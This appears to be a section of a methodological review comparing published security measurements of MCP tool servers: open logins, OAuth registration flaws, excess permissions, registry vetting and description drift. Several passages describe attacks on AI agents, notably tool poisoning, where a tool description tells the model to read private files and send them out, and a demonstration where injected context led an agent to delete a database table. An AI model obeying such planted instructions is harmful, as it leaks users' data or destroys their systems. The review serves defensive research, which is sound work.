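Padilla's last two runs found 464 and 296 servers, with 271 in both. The estimate is 464 × 296 / 271, or about 507. The standard formula for sampling error gives a narrow 95 percent interval of roughly 495 to 518, but the study itself recorded 640 servers, and Censys had found over 21,000 two months earlier.

The main problem is that the two runs were not independent. If each had been a separate random sample of 21,000 online servers, they would have had six or seven servers in common, not 271. Both runs used the same eleven sources and the same kind of probe, so a server missing from all eleven sources could not appear in either. Servers also differ in how easy they are to find, and one that responds quickly and never sleeps is likely to appear in both runs. Both effects increase the overlap, m, and lower the estimate, so 507 describes, at best, the servers that were easy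 to find through those sources.

The formula also assumes a closed population, in which no servers appear or disappear between scans. Random departures alone cause little error, because they reduce n2 and m in the same proportion, so the estimate still holds for the date of the first scan. Departures and arrivals together raise the estimate above the true number on either date. Turnover therefore cannot explain why 507 is so far below the Censys count. It may explain why 507 is below 640, since researchers can find more servers over nine days than are running on any one day. Servers that change address also raise the estimate, because the researcher fails to match them, which lowers m.

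A better design would use two sources that find servers in different ways, such as an internet-wide scan of IP addresses and a search of certificate logs. The researcher would test both sets of candidates on the same day, with the same probe and definition of a server. Suppose the scan confirmed 12,000 servers and the log search 600, with 300 in both. The estimated total would be 12,000 × 600 / 300, or 24,000.

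These sources may still overlap more than they would by chance, since scanning companies can take hostnames from certificate logs. A third source lets the researcher estimate some of that dependence. Some servers are also easier to find than others, and separate estimates for shared cloud platforms and ordinary hosts would help account for this.

To deal with turnover, the researcher can scan several times within a day and repeat the whole set each month, which ecologists call a robust design. The scans within a day show how often the probe misses a running server, and the monthly sets can then show how many servers actually appear and disappear. Every scan would still miss a server with an unlisted hostname and an unusual path, so the estimated count would remain a lower bound.

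## Login checks: how many servers are open, and what open means

Estimates of the share of tool servers that don't require a login range from about 12 percent to 100 percent. They differ mostly because researchers tried different requests without a credential and excluded different servers from the total. The choice of request matters because a server may complete a handshake without a credential but refuse every request that follows.

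### Four cases

Some operators require the client to log in before the server responds to anything. The Vibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, a first-person account of an audit that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, gives the official servers of Slack, Linear and GitHub as examples.

Other operators leave the tool listing open and check for a credential only when someone calls a tool. Google's integrations work this way, according to the same account. A stranger can read what the tools do and what inputs they take, but gets a 401 error when trying to use one. An outsider can still learn something about the operator's business and how it organizes its data from the tools' names and inputs.

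The remaining servers require no credential for the listing or for tool calls. Some are open because the operator forgot the login or never considered it. Others are open on purpose, such as a few Cruz found that only give AI applications access to public documentation. A public weather server would be another example. An outsider cannot tell from a server's replies whether it was left open deliberately or by accident.

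A server left open deliberately can still be harmful. One operator told the auditor "It's open on purpose" about a server whose tools create and host websites. The operator may well want strangers to use these tools, but some strangers will presumably use them for fraud.

| Case | Listing without a credential | Tool call without a credential | What a researcher must do to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
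| Login required throughout | Refused | Refused | Request the listing (rung 3) |
| Open listing, calls refused | Returned | Refused | Call a tool (rung 4) |
| Open listing, open calls | Returned | Accepted | Call a tool (rung 4) |
| Open on purpose | Returned | Accepted | Call a tool, then ask the operator |

Even calling a tool without logging in shows at most whether that tool is open, since a server can let anyone read records but require a login to change them. A failed call is ambiguous because, as Censys points out, a listed tool may need some other credential, such as a personal token, or may not work at all.

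### Open servers that hold credentials for other systems

The most serious case is an open server that stores credentials for another system. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, calls such servers "privileged proxies".

Suppose a company connects a tool server to its customer database and saves the database password in the server's settings. The database requires a login, and only the tool server has the password. If the tool server doesn't check who is calling, a stranger can call its search tool, and the server will log in to the database with the stored password and return the customer records. The database is working correctly, because the request came from an authorized client. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the systems behind a tool server evaluate each request by the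 server's identity and cannot identify who made the original call.

The damage a stranger can do depends on the credential the server stores and on what the tools do with it. An open weather server that reads public data exposes little. If the server stores the key to a paid service, strangers can use the service at the operator's expense, and Cruz notes that enough requests could get the key blocked. If it stores the password to an internal mailbox, strangers can read the mail.

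The operator is also unlikely to notice a stranger using the server. The server sends the same kind of request with the same credential as usual, so there are no failed logins to trigger an alert. Wiz suggests adding a login or limiting the stored credential so that it can't access anything sensitive.

A login helps only if the server applies it to each caller. Huang and colleagues analysed the code of 6,137 servers and judged that 2,846 of them (46.4 percent) handled authorization insecurely. Some had no checks. Others checked once and kept the result, so after one user had granted the server access to an account, the next caller could use that account without logging in. The researchers call this caller identity confusion.

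The 46.4 percent is a share of published code, and it combines missing checks with reused ones. Many of these programs may run only on their owner's computer, where few strangers could exploit the flaw. According to The Vibeish's account, almost no servers with a login checked whether the caller was allowed to use the particular tool, so one valid key gave access to all the tools.

### Why the rates differ

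Knostic found an open listing on all 119 servers in its sample, and Goldberg concluded that none were secure. Knostic had drawn the sample from servers that answered an anonymous handshake, which excluded any server with a login in front of everything. A server in the sample could therefore count as closed only if it accepted the handshake and then refused the listing. If the sample was random, the exact binomial method puts the share of servers that did this below about 3 percent, so a server with an open handshake almost always had an open listing too. The result does not show how many MCP servers lack a login, or how many allow open calls, since Knostic called no tools.

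Censys' count of 12,520 services has the same limitation. Censys notes that its scanner could not have listed the services' contents if they had properly implemented OAuth. Bitsight's roughly 1,000 servers all lacked authorization because Cruz counted only servers without it.

Zhou and colleagues included servers that require a login in their total, so their rate of open servers is more informative. Of the 7,973 servers they confirmed, 3,233 (40.55 percent) had no authentication on the tool interface, 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29 percent) used a fixed token or API key. They state that any client can invoke tools on the 3,233 open servers, but their automated check only sent a handshake and recorded how each server handled authentication, so some of these servers may refuse actual calls. The program also kept only servers that returned a well-formed MCP reply. It probably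 excluded servers that rejected the handshake with a bare 401 error, which would make the 40.55 percent somewhat too high.

A widely repeated figure is that 41 percent of servers (214 of 518) had no authentication. It comes from the audit that The Vibeish describes, and appears to originate with the pseudonymous author kai_security_ai, who published *I Scanned Every Server in the Official MCP Registry*. Moth's *Someone Scanned Every AI Agent Server in the Official Registry* breaks down the rest: about 20 percent of all the servers required a login for MCP itself, and about 38 percent left MCP open but required a key for the service behind it.

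That audit supports three different rates. About 79 percent of the servers had an open listing, if all of the 38 percent worked the way The Vibeish describes. Forty-one percent had no login at either layer. Only 156 servers, or 30 percent, both lacked a login and offered callable tools, and neither account says whether the auditor called any of the tools to check.

The set of 518 servers was also incomplete. Moth describes it as the whole official registry, but according to The Vibeish, it includes servers from elsewhere. Cyber Craft's *State of MCP Security* found 9,538 servers in that registry around March 2026, of which 1,529 used HTTP.

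Kai (Beget), who apparently also ran the first audit, later reported in *I Scanned 706 MCP Servers* that 30 percent had no authentication, down from 41 percent. But 30 percent of 706 is about 212 servers, almost exactly the number found open in the first audit. Either nearly all the added servers had a login, or the author changed what counted as open. The second explanation is quite possible, because 30 percent of the first 518 servers offered callable tools without a login.

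Bloomberry, on a page last updated in March 2026, reports that 38.7 percent of the servers whose login method the author could determine had "no authentication", meaning that anyone could connect and list the tools. This is close to the 40.55 and 41 percent in the other two studies, but the studies defined openness differently and drew on different populations, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

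Cyber Craft's own scan produced a very different result. Of the 1,529 HTTP servers, 105 completed the handshake without a credential and about 800 returned a 401 or 403 error. The 105 open servers made up only 12 percent of these two groups combined. A survey that counted only servers that completed the handshake would have reported 100 percent as open from the same scan.

In Wang and colleagues' October 2026 sample from the same registry, 918 entries either gave a usable reply or returned a login error, and 68 percent of those accepted at least an opening message without a login. The rise from 12 to 68 percent is more likely due to differences between the probes than to growth in the registry, because a firewall that blocks scanners can return a 403, just as a server that requires a login can. The registry had grown a great deal, but growth alone could explain the rise only if the new entries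 were overwhelmingly open.

The October figure is more trustworthy because it comes from a random sample taken on a known date. Cyber Craft promotes its own trust scores and certification, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. The outcomes it lists add up to only about 1,200 of the 1,529 servers. It also says that 82 percent of the HTTP servers require a login without declaring it, which would be about 1,250 servers, but only about 800 refused its scanner.

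Only Wiz measured open listings and open calls separately. Of the internet-reachable servers it found in cloud environments, about 70 percent returned their full listing to an anonymous caller, about 42 percent returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10 percent exposed a sensitive system. If each group is a subset of the one before it, three in five servers with an open listing also answered a call, and one in seven exposed a sensitive system.

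These are the best figures on open calls, but Wiz published percentages without the number of servers they were based on. Its researchers also avoided tools that write or delete, so the 42 percent covers only reading. Wiz secures corporate clouds, so it will see more business systems, and probably fewer hobby projects, than an internet-wide scan.

Nearly all the servers Wiz found reported the original 2024 protocol version, and Wiz partly blames old software for the missing logins. But the servers may have repeated the version that the scanner proposed, so the reported version is poor evidence of why they have no login.

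| Source | Servers in the denominator | What counts as open | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 119 that had answered an anonymous handshake | Listing | 100% |
| Censys | 12,520 that its scanner could read without a login | Handshake | 100%, by selection |
| Wiz | Internet-reachable servers in cloud environments, number not published | Listing | About 70% |
| Wiz | The same servers | Reading data through a tool call | About 42% |
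| Wang and colleagues | 918 registry entries that replied or asked for a login | Handshake or discovery request | 68% |
| The Vibeish | 518 from the official registry and elsewhere | No login for MCP or the service behind it | 41% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 that returned a valid MCP reply | No login detected on the tool interface | 40.55% |
| Bloomberry | Servers with a known login method | Listing | 38.7% |
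| Kai (Beget) | 706 | "No authentication", not defined further | 30% |
| Cyber Craft | About 905 that replied or refused | Handshake | 12% |

### No OAuth does not mean no login

Padilla reports that 380 of the 414 servers in the July 2026 attack tests, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth. The paper's discussion calls this "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers", a much stronger claim, because a server without OAuth may still require a static token or an API key. The paper lists both among the observed login methods.

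In the same paper's run of 21 July, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23 percent) required no credential for tool calls, a quarter of the headline rate. Discovery stopped at the tool listing, so even this count may be based on the login method the scanner detected rather than on actual calls.

Padilla treats tokens as nearly worthless because static tokens were often predictable or empty in the project's vulnerability reports. But those reports concern servers that Padilla had already found to be flawed, so they aren't evidence of how well tokens protect other servers.

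In Zhou and colleagues' data, the share of servers counted as open depends heavily on how "open" is defined. About 70 percent of the servers lacked OAuth, but only 40.55 percent had no login.

Padilla's choice of servers pushes the rate up further. The confirmed total of 640 excludes servers that refused the handshake because the scanner hadn't logged in. Padilla also left 226 of the 640 out of the tests because they rejected the probes, replied in the wrong format or had gone offline. If all 226 used OAuth, the share without it would fall to 59 percent of the 640, and if none did, it would rise to 95 percent. Both figures still exclude the servers that refused the handshake.

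The ethics statement limits testing to servers "with no authentication requirement", but 34 of the 414 evidently had OAuth. Most likely, those servers answered the handshake and the listing request but required a login when someone called a tool.

### What strangers could reach

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of servers without authentication and found mostly tests and demonstrations, with no apparent sensitive data. The exception was the server running customer-management software, which held more than 5,000 business records. Its operator had meant it for internal use and left out the login by mistake. The paper does not give the sample size, so readers cannot calculate a rate from this one case.

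Wiz found more serious cases, including some at Fortune 500 companies. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that held security cases and passwords. A third listed the weaknesses an organization had found in its own software, including the file and line of each, along with those it had dismissed as false alarms.

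The Vibeish's account reports that 32 of the 214 servers without authentication (15 percent) have tools that act on the outside world, for example by sending email, posting to social media or starting software builds. The count appears to be based on the tools' advertised functions. Wiz also did not run such tools and could not confirm that they would all work.

Most open servers therefore probably pose little risk, but a small share pose a very serious one. The harm depends on how many open servers hold valuable credentials, so the overall rate of missing logins is a poor guide to it. Wiz's 10 percent is the only published estimate of that kind here, and it applies to corporate clouds.

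### Whether the logins work

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether servers that use OAuth had set it up safely. After the user approves an OAuth login, the authorization server sends a short-lived code to the client's return address, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. If an attacker chose the return address, the attacker would receive the code and might be able to obtain the token.

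Traditionally, a developer registers an application with each service by hand and gives its return address in advance. This is impractical when any AI application might connect to any tool server. With dynamic client registration, the application sends its name and return address to a registration page meant for programs and receives an identifier automatically.

This page accepted any return address from an anonymous applicant on 114 of the 119 servers the researchers tested. An attacker could register their own address and persuade someone to follow a login link. The victim would log in on the genuine website and approve the request, and the code would go to the attacker. A consent page that shows the return address gives the victim a chance to notice, but 72 of the 119 servers did not show it.

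OAuth also has a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client creates a one-time secret when the login begins and must present it to exchange the code, so a thief who has only the code cannot exchange it. The researchers found that 81 servers let a client skip PKCE or use a weak form of it. Enforcing PKCE would not stop the registration attack, because the attacker starts that login and knows the secret.

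Many tool servers also act as clients. A server for editing documents may first check the user's login and then obtain a second token from the company that stores the documents. This arrangement, called delegated authorization, involves two logins that the server has to keep matched. Zhou and colleagues found it on 81 of the 119 servers, and 18 of those had a flaw in it. Twelve servers used PKCE for the first login but not for the second. Seven stored the final return address in a value that passed through the user's browser, and did not check whether anyone had changed it.

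The researchers confirmed 325 of their program's 379 alerts by hand. Their counts for individual types of flaw add up to 335, but the discrepancy hardly affects the findings. Every server had at least one flaw, and 115 of them (96.6 percent) had a flaw in client registration.

### From 2,428 servers to 119

The 119 are about 5 percent of the servers on which Zhou and colleagues detected OAuth.

| Reason for exclusion | Servers excluded | Servers left |
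|---|---|---|
| (All servers with OAuth) | | 2,428 |
| Advertised no registration page | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicate of another entry | 387 | 731 |
| Required no login after all | 32 | 699 |
| Registration page did not exist | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or execution failed | 207 | 442 |
| Strict company access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Skipped the user's part of the login | 7 | 119 |

The largest exclusion affects the headline result most, because a server without dynamic client registration cannot have a flaw in that feature. The 96.6 percent therefore does not describe OAuth servers in general. Even if the same rate held for all 1,118 servers that advertised a registration page, only about 44 percent of the 2,428 would have such a flaw. The paper's finding that all 119 supported dynamic registration also follows from how the researchers chose them.

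Excluding the 316 servers with strict access controls probably raised the rate as well, since companies that restrict who can log in may also restrict who can register. If none of the 316 had a registration flaw, the rate for both groups together would be 26 percent. That is an extreme assumption, but the tests can't rule it out.

The survey also made an error in the opposite direction. It counted 32 servers as protected that advertised OAuth but turned out not to require a login. Some of the other 1,310 may do the same, which would make the 40.55 percent figure slightly too low.

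Dynamic registration requires a server to admit applications it has never seen, so a registration page that accepts any return address is close to the feature's purpose. The high rate therefore reflects the feature's design as much as operators' carelessness. Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting the permitted addresses or replacing dynamic registration with Client ID Metadata Documents, in which an application describes itself in a file at a web address it controls.

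The researchers confirmed the 325 flaws using their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. Their reports led to nine CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly catalogued flaws. Seven are for registration pages that accepted any return address. An eighth is for the customer-records server, which had no login to test.

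## Published tool listings: permissions and descriptions

A researcher can learn a good deal about a server's tools from its tool listing, without running any of them. A registry entry contains much less. In the official MCP registry, an entry has a description of the server, the packages to install, the address of any hosted copy and a version history. The registry caps the description at 100 characters (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*), and Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. Anyone studying the tools therefore needs to get a listing from the server (rung 3) or a scan database (rung 1), or extract the definitions from published code (rung 0).

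### Sorting servers by tool name

Censys used tool names to infer what the 12,520 services in its April 2026 survey were for. It wrote a large set of regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and assigned a service to a group if its tool names matched that group's patterns. A service could belong to several groups. These are some of them:

| Group | What the tool names suggest | Services |
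|---|---|---|
| Data access | Querying databases | 1,056 |
| System control | Running commands, managing processes | 687 |
| Agent memory | Storing information for AI agents between tasks | 642 |
| Observability | Reading logs and monitoring data | 411 |
| Email | Sending and reading email, texts and notifications | 145 |
| Payment processing | Creating and looking up charges | 9 |

Roughly 90 services had a tool named for running commands, and many of the tool descriptions also mentioned shell access (use of the machine's command line) or running code. One service, apparently on someone's personal laptop, advertised a full shell and the ability to read and change the clipboard.

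The categories leave out at least 5,316 of the 11,379 services with tools, or 47 percent. The nine main categories add up to 5,700 services, and Censys mentions another 363 in health care and local government. The number left out is higher if any service was counted more than once. Some of the uncategorized services could have powerful tools with names the patterns did not match.

A matching name is also weak evidence that the tool is powerful. A command tool may run only inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. A database tool may come from a template that nobody has connected to a database, which Censys hopes is true of many of the 1,056. Other servers may ask for a credential when someone calls the tool. Censys didn't call any of the tools, so its counts cover only advertised functions.

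A tool's input specification reveals a little about what the tool can do. A tool that accepts any text as a command is probably more powerful than one that offers a choice of three reports. Software can compare these specifications reliably because they are nearly always well formed. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no fatal errors in the specifications of 2,766 tools. But a specification shows only what input a tool accepts, not what the code does with that input.

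Afsar also checked how often developers add the optional safety labels, such as read-only or destructive. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the registry's npm packages that run locally, and tried to start each one once, without credentials. The 195 servers that completed the handshake listed 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no safety labels. Among servers with tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, so a missing label mostly reflects the developer's habits and is little evidence about the particular tool. In a smaller, hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5 percent of tools were unlabelled, which suggests that surveys of well-known servers overstate how common labelling is.

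### The same number in two studies

Padilla also reports the figure 687, but for "tool instances" that offered shell access without a login, in a pool of 640 confirmed servers. Censys counted services, not tools, in a set almost 20 times as large, and its system-control group covers more than shell access. Padilla does not explain the match. It may be chance or a copying error, but in either case neither figure is evidence for the other.

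Padilla's count of 687 shell tools looks high against the paper's other results. The paper describes its critical-rated servers as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and the three runs that recorded this rating found 17, 41 and 35 of them. Even if no server appeared in more than one run, that is only 93 servers, which would have to average more than seven shell tools each to reach 687. Censys found an average of 6.5 tools, resources and prompts of every kind per service. Padilla's first run did not record the rating, but it confirmed only 72 servers, and counting them all as critical would still leave an average of more than four shell tools per server.

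### More permission than the purpose needs

It is harder to measure whether a server has too much permission than whether it has a powerful tool, because the researcher must also know what access the server needs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an email-summarizing tool that can also send and delete messages. It adds that excess permissions tend to grow because developers request more access for new features and do not give up the access that retired features used.

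A researcher can spot excess tools on a narrow server, such as one for weather, by comparing its listing with its stated purpose. This works less well for a general-purpose server. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, some for reading proposed code changes and others for deleting files. All of them fit the purpose of managing code on GitHub, but someone who only wants summaries needs very few. Which tools are excessive depends on the user's task, which the listing doesn't show. Most host applications also have no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset.

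Counting powerful functions avoids this problem but measures something different. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. Much of this use is necessary. A weather tool, for example, needs the network to fetch live forecasts.

Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for patterns associated with over-broad scope and flagged 127 of them (0.88 percent). Kraishan checked 42 of the flagged cases by hand and found that only 10 were genuine, which lowers the estimate to 0.21 percent. That estimate covers only a few recognizable coding patterns, so the share of servers with more permission than they need could be far higher.

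### Why a model may obey a description

A host collects tool descriptions from every connected server and gives them to the model along with the user's request. As Padilla points out, the model reads the descriptions as trusted context. The descriptions and the request both reach the model as text, and it has no dependable way to distinguish information about a tool from an instruction it should follow.

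Tool poisoning takes advantage of this. Censys found one server, openly labeled as malicious, with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's machine and include their contents in the tool's input. If the model complies and has another tool that can read files, the server receives the private data in what looks like an ordinary tool call. The code that adds the numbers can be correct, and the user may see only the sum. Censys concluded that the server was a demonstration.

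The model reads all the descriptions before it chooses a tool, so a poisoned description can also change how the model uses other tools. This attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, so a researcher who tests only what tools do when called could miss it.

### How common tool poisoning is

Published rates of tool poisoning range from zero to about 11 percent. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5.5 percent in a study of 1,899 open-source servers. A year later, Padilla reported it on 47 of 414 live servers (11.4 percent). Kraishan, with the largest collection of code, found none.

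Padilla's category covers much more than hidden instructions, since it also includes servers that accepted a false tool definition from the tester and servers whose listings changed between two requests. Padilla does not break down the 47 affected servers by type of finding, so the 11.4 percent should not be read as the share with poisoned descriptions. To check the wording of descriptions, Padilla's program compared them with 47 known phrases (the match with the number of affected servers is apparently a coincidence). Padilla also warns that such counts may change as the program improves.

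Kraishan's check found no poisoned tool definitions, but the program could extract definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it had fetched. Kraishan's upper limit of 0.027 percent on the poisoning rate assumes that the check covered all 14,353 servers. With 4,238 repositories as the denominator, the same formula gives about 0.09 percent. That is still very low, but it applies only to overt instructions of the kind in published demonstrations. Kraishan had no hits to verify, and the study gives no way to estimate how many disguised instructions the check missed.

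At a rate of 5.5 percent, about 230 of Kraishan's 4,238 repositories would have had poisoned tools. Kraishan found none, and chance cannot explain a difference that large. Kraishan suggests that differences between published MCP rates may come from how each scanner is calibrated as much as from the servers, and calibration is probably the main reason for the difference here.

Scanners flag many legitimate tool descriptions as suspicious. A developer may instruct the model to look up a customer number before it calls a billing tool, or put a warning in capitals because the model keeps failing to follow it. In April 2026, AppSec Santa ran two open-source scanners on 33 local servers with 433 tools and judged only six of the 27 resulting alerts to be genuine concerns. The malware-analysis service VirusTotal (2025) had a related problem when it reviewed 17,845 likely server projects on GitHub,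 and had to narrow its search from security flaws in general to signs of deliberate malice.

| Source | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Tool poisoning, by automated analysis | 5.5% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Suspicious wording, false tools or changing listings | 47 servers (11.4%) |
| Kraishan | Tool definitions from 4,238 repositories | Overt hidden instructions | 0 |
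| AppSec Santa | 433 tools on 33 local servers | Scanner alerts that held up on review | 6 of 27 |

A tool's description alone does not prove malice. An instruction to send data to an outside address could be an attack, a clumsy backup feature or a teaching example. To prove malice, a researcher would have to show that the instruction works against the user and that its author intended this, for instance by finding code that collects the stolen data. The table therefore mostly measures how descriptions are worded, and the true rate of malicious descriptions is probably well below the two higher figures.

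### What registries check

Few registries seem to review servers before listing them. The company OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces as a test, and nine accepted it without review. Only GitHub's registry blocked it.

OX then studied 15,465 listed servers and reported in The Hacker News that it had found no marketplace vetting. This is hard to reconcile with OX's earlier test, because Muncaster names GitHub's registry as one of those in the study. "Very little vetting" would fit the evidence better. OX's article gives the number of registries as five, while Muncaster's gives it as three.

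The hostname analysis needed only registry entries and address lookups, which involve no contact with the tool servers themselves. OX reduced the 15,465 entries to 5,095 different hostnames and checked where each one led:

- **Dead addresses.** About 2.3 percent of the hostnames (some 117) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server, and could answer them with a new set of tools.
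- **Consumer tunnels.** About 0.45 percent (some 23) used services that relay traffic to a personal machine, probably on a home network.
- **Location.** Another 15.6 percent led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This may break a company's rules on where its data can go, but it is not a security flaw.

Six expired domains out of 5,095 is a tiny share, but each gives an attacker a cheap and practical way to take over a server's identity. The tunnels are weaker evidence, since a server on a home machine may be well protected.

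Registries also list many servers that do not work. In Afsar's random sample, 150 of the 400 servers failed the handshake for reasons other than missing credentials. A registry that started each server before listing it would have caught many of these failures.

Users without a reliable review might look at ratings and badges instead. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared security findings with directory information for 9,695 servers and concluded that neither popularity nor verification badges reliably indicated security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of findings, although popular projects did somewhat better once the analysis accounted for the age and size of their code.

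### Drift after publication

Even a careful review applies only to the version the reviewer saw. Kraishan's census, published in September 2026, measured how often registry entries change afterwards. It started from all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August. The code scan covered the 14,353 servers whose source Kraishan could fetch. For the drift analysis, Kraishan took the 8,900 servers with more than one published version and compared the description, packages and remote addresses in successive versions.

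Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1 percent had changed at least one of the three. Kraishan classes a change as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes, and 40.6 percent of the servers had at least one silent change. Every rewritten description counts as silent, and 3,242 servers had one, about 90 percent of all servers with a silent change. Many of these edits may just be corrections. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, which fits developers tidying up a new entry.

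Moves to a different host matter more for security, and 4.2 percent of the 8,900 had made one. Kraishan assumes that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

Bharti took 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days, from April to July 2026, and found that 75.2 percent of the servers with enough observations never changed. This is a lower rate of change than the census found, mostly because the studies use different denominators. Kraishan left out servers with only one version, which cannot have changed between versions. If they are included, the 4,547 servers that changed make up 21 percent of the registry, close to the 24.8 percent in Bharti's data. The studies also differ in the period they cover and in what they count as a change.

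Bharti also shows how quickly a review goes out of date. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of entries had changed, but only 3.3 percent had a new description. Changes were most frequent in a server's first week, so checking the servers with the most past changes would miss many new ones. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, reviewing the description again whenever its hash changes, and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals.

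In the code scan, servers with silent drift had about three times the odds of a serious finding (odds ratio 2.96). Kraishan suggests that both may come from careless development. Project size could also explain part of the link, because larger projects had more findings and may publish more updates. The comparison did not adjust for size.

Both studies compared the registry's short summaries, not the descriptions that the model reads, so neither could observe drift in the tools themselves. A server could add a dangerous tool and still count as unchanged. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, almost all hosts enable new tools automatically, so an agent could gain a tool that deletes repositories without its user approving or noticing the change. To measure this drift, a researcher would have to save complete tool listings and compare them over weeks or months. Padilla's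 program compared listings only within a single session, about 30 seconds apart.

### The credential and the code

A tool listing does not include the credentials the server uses to reach other systems. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88 percent needed credentials and 53 percent relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys.

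Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, measured how often tool servers for databases request more access than their code uses. They found 272 servers for databases that use SQL, the standard database language, among 10,862 public records, and obtained the code of 254. They classified both the access requested in each server's setup instructions and the operations in its code into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administering the database. For 207 servers (81.5 percent), the instructions specified a higher level than the code used. Forty-seven servers requested full administrative control, although the code of 31 of those contained only operations that read or add records.

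This rate is far above Kraishan's 0.21 percent for over-broad scope, mainly because Ma and colleagues studied only database servers and compared the access each one requested with the access it used. Their rate is based on the access requested in the instructions, but a careful operator may supply a credential with fewer permissions. The comparison also leaves out queries that the server receives only at runtime, so a general query tool may need more access than its code shows.

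In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave an administrator's credential to a reporting server meant only to read data. Manipulated text in the agent's context then led the agent to request an administrative operation, and the database deleted a table of user records. With a read-only credential, the database would have refused the same request, even though the tool listing could have been identical.

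A listing also cannot show whether a description matches the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and used a language model to compare each description with the tool's code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93 percent), and 35 percent of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

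The researchers checked 400 of the model's judgments by hand. Eight of 200 reported mismatches were wrong, and five of 200 tools that the model had passed did have a mismatch. Applying these error rates to the 17,030 tools with descriptions raises the estimate to about 2,200 mismatches, or 13 percent.

Most of the mismatches don't look like attacks. In the most common type, at 35 percent, the description overstated what the code could do. One tool described as providing weather forecasts actually looked up exchange rates. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out effects such as changing files, using excessive resources or sending data elsewhere. These cases are more worrying for permissions, because a tool that appears only to search files may also upload the search terms. A researcher can find such behavior by reading the published code, but OX warns that a remote server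 may run code that differs from its public repository.

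## Code and laboratory copies: testing without touching live servers

If a tool server's code is public, researchers can look for flaws in it without contacting anyone's live system. They download the code, build it and run it on their own isolated machine. They can go as far as an attack test, rung 5 of the ladder of contact, on this laboratory copy, and other people notice only the download.

Isolating a laboratory copy matters because some servers are malicious. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the security scanner mcp-scan has to start a server to inspect it, so any harmful start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A copy with internet access could also pass test input on to a real service. Cutting the connection prevents this, but tools that depend on the service then stop working.

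### Getting the code to run

Many servers don't start as published, often because a setting is missing or the code refers to a folder that exists only on the developer's computer. Repairing thousands by hand would take too long, so Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent in *MCPZoo*. The agent reads a project's code and writes instructions for packaging it in a container, which holds a program together with the software it needs. If the build fails, the agent reads the error log, changes the instructions and tries again until the build works or it reaches a retry limit. A server counts as runnable only if the container starts and answers basic MCP requests, such as one for its tool listing. By late December 2025, 16,356 of 56,053 distinct servers (29 percent) had passed.

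*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) presents an updated version of the collection, published in July 2026. Several agents now share the work and also repair faults that appear only once a server is running. The collection has 64,611 unique servers, 15 percent more than before, but the number that can be run and tested has more than doubled, to over 37,288 (58 percent).

The 42 percent of servers that don't run may well differ from those that do. A server that needs a paid account or a company's internal database is harder to start than a calculator server, and it probably has more valuable access. Repairs can also affect the results, for instance if an agent fills in a setting that a real operator would choose differently.

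### Counting alerts and counting servers

Chen and colleagues ran existing security scanners on the collection, and the scanners flagged 96.89 percent of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results also often conflicted.

The 96.89 percent is a share of servers, while the precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so multiplying the two (which gives a little under half) doesn't give the share of servers that are risky. One server can raise many alerts. Suppose scanners flag 97 of 100 servers with 400 alerts in total, and 200 of the alerts are correct. If the correct alerts are spread evenly, all 97 servers have a real problem. If five servers have 40 correct alerts each, the other 92 have only false ones, and the share of risky servers is 5 percent. The published figures fit both cases. To tell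 them apart, a researcher would have to pick servers at random, check every alert on each one, and count the servers with at least one correct alert.

*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports results both by flaw and by server. Its program searched the code of 15,452 servers for places where outside input can reach a dangerous operation. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 549 candidate flaws on 424 servers. Their review confirmed 118 flaws on 87 servers, which is 21 percent of the candidates and 21 percent of the flagged servers. The two rates are similar because the program found only 1.3 candidates per flagged server on average. The 87 servers are 0.6 percent of all those searched. This is a minimum, because the program surely missed some flaws and the reviewers applied strict criteria.

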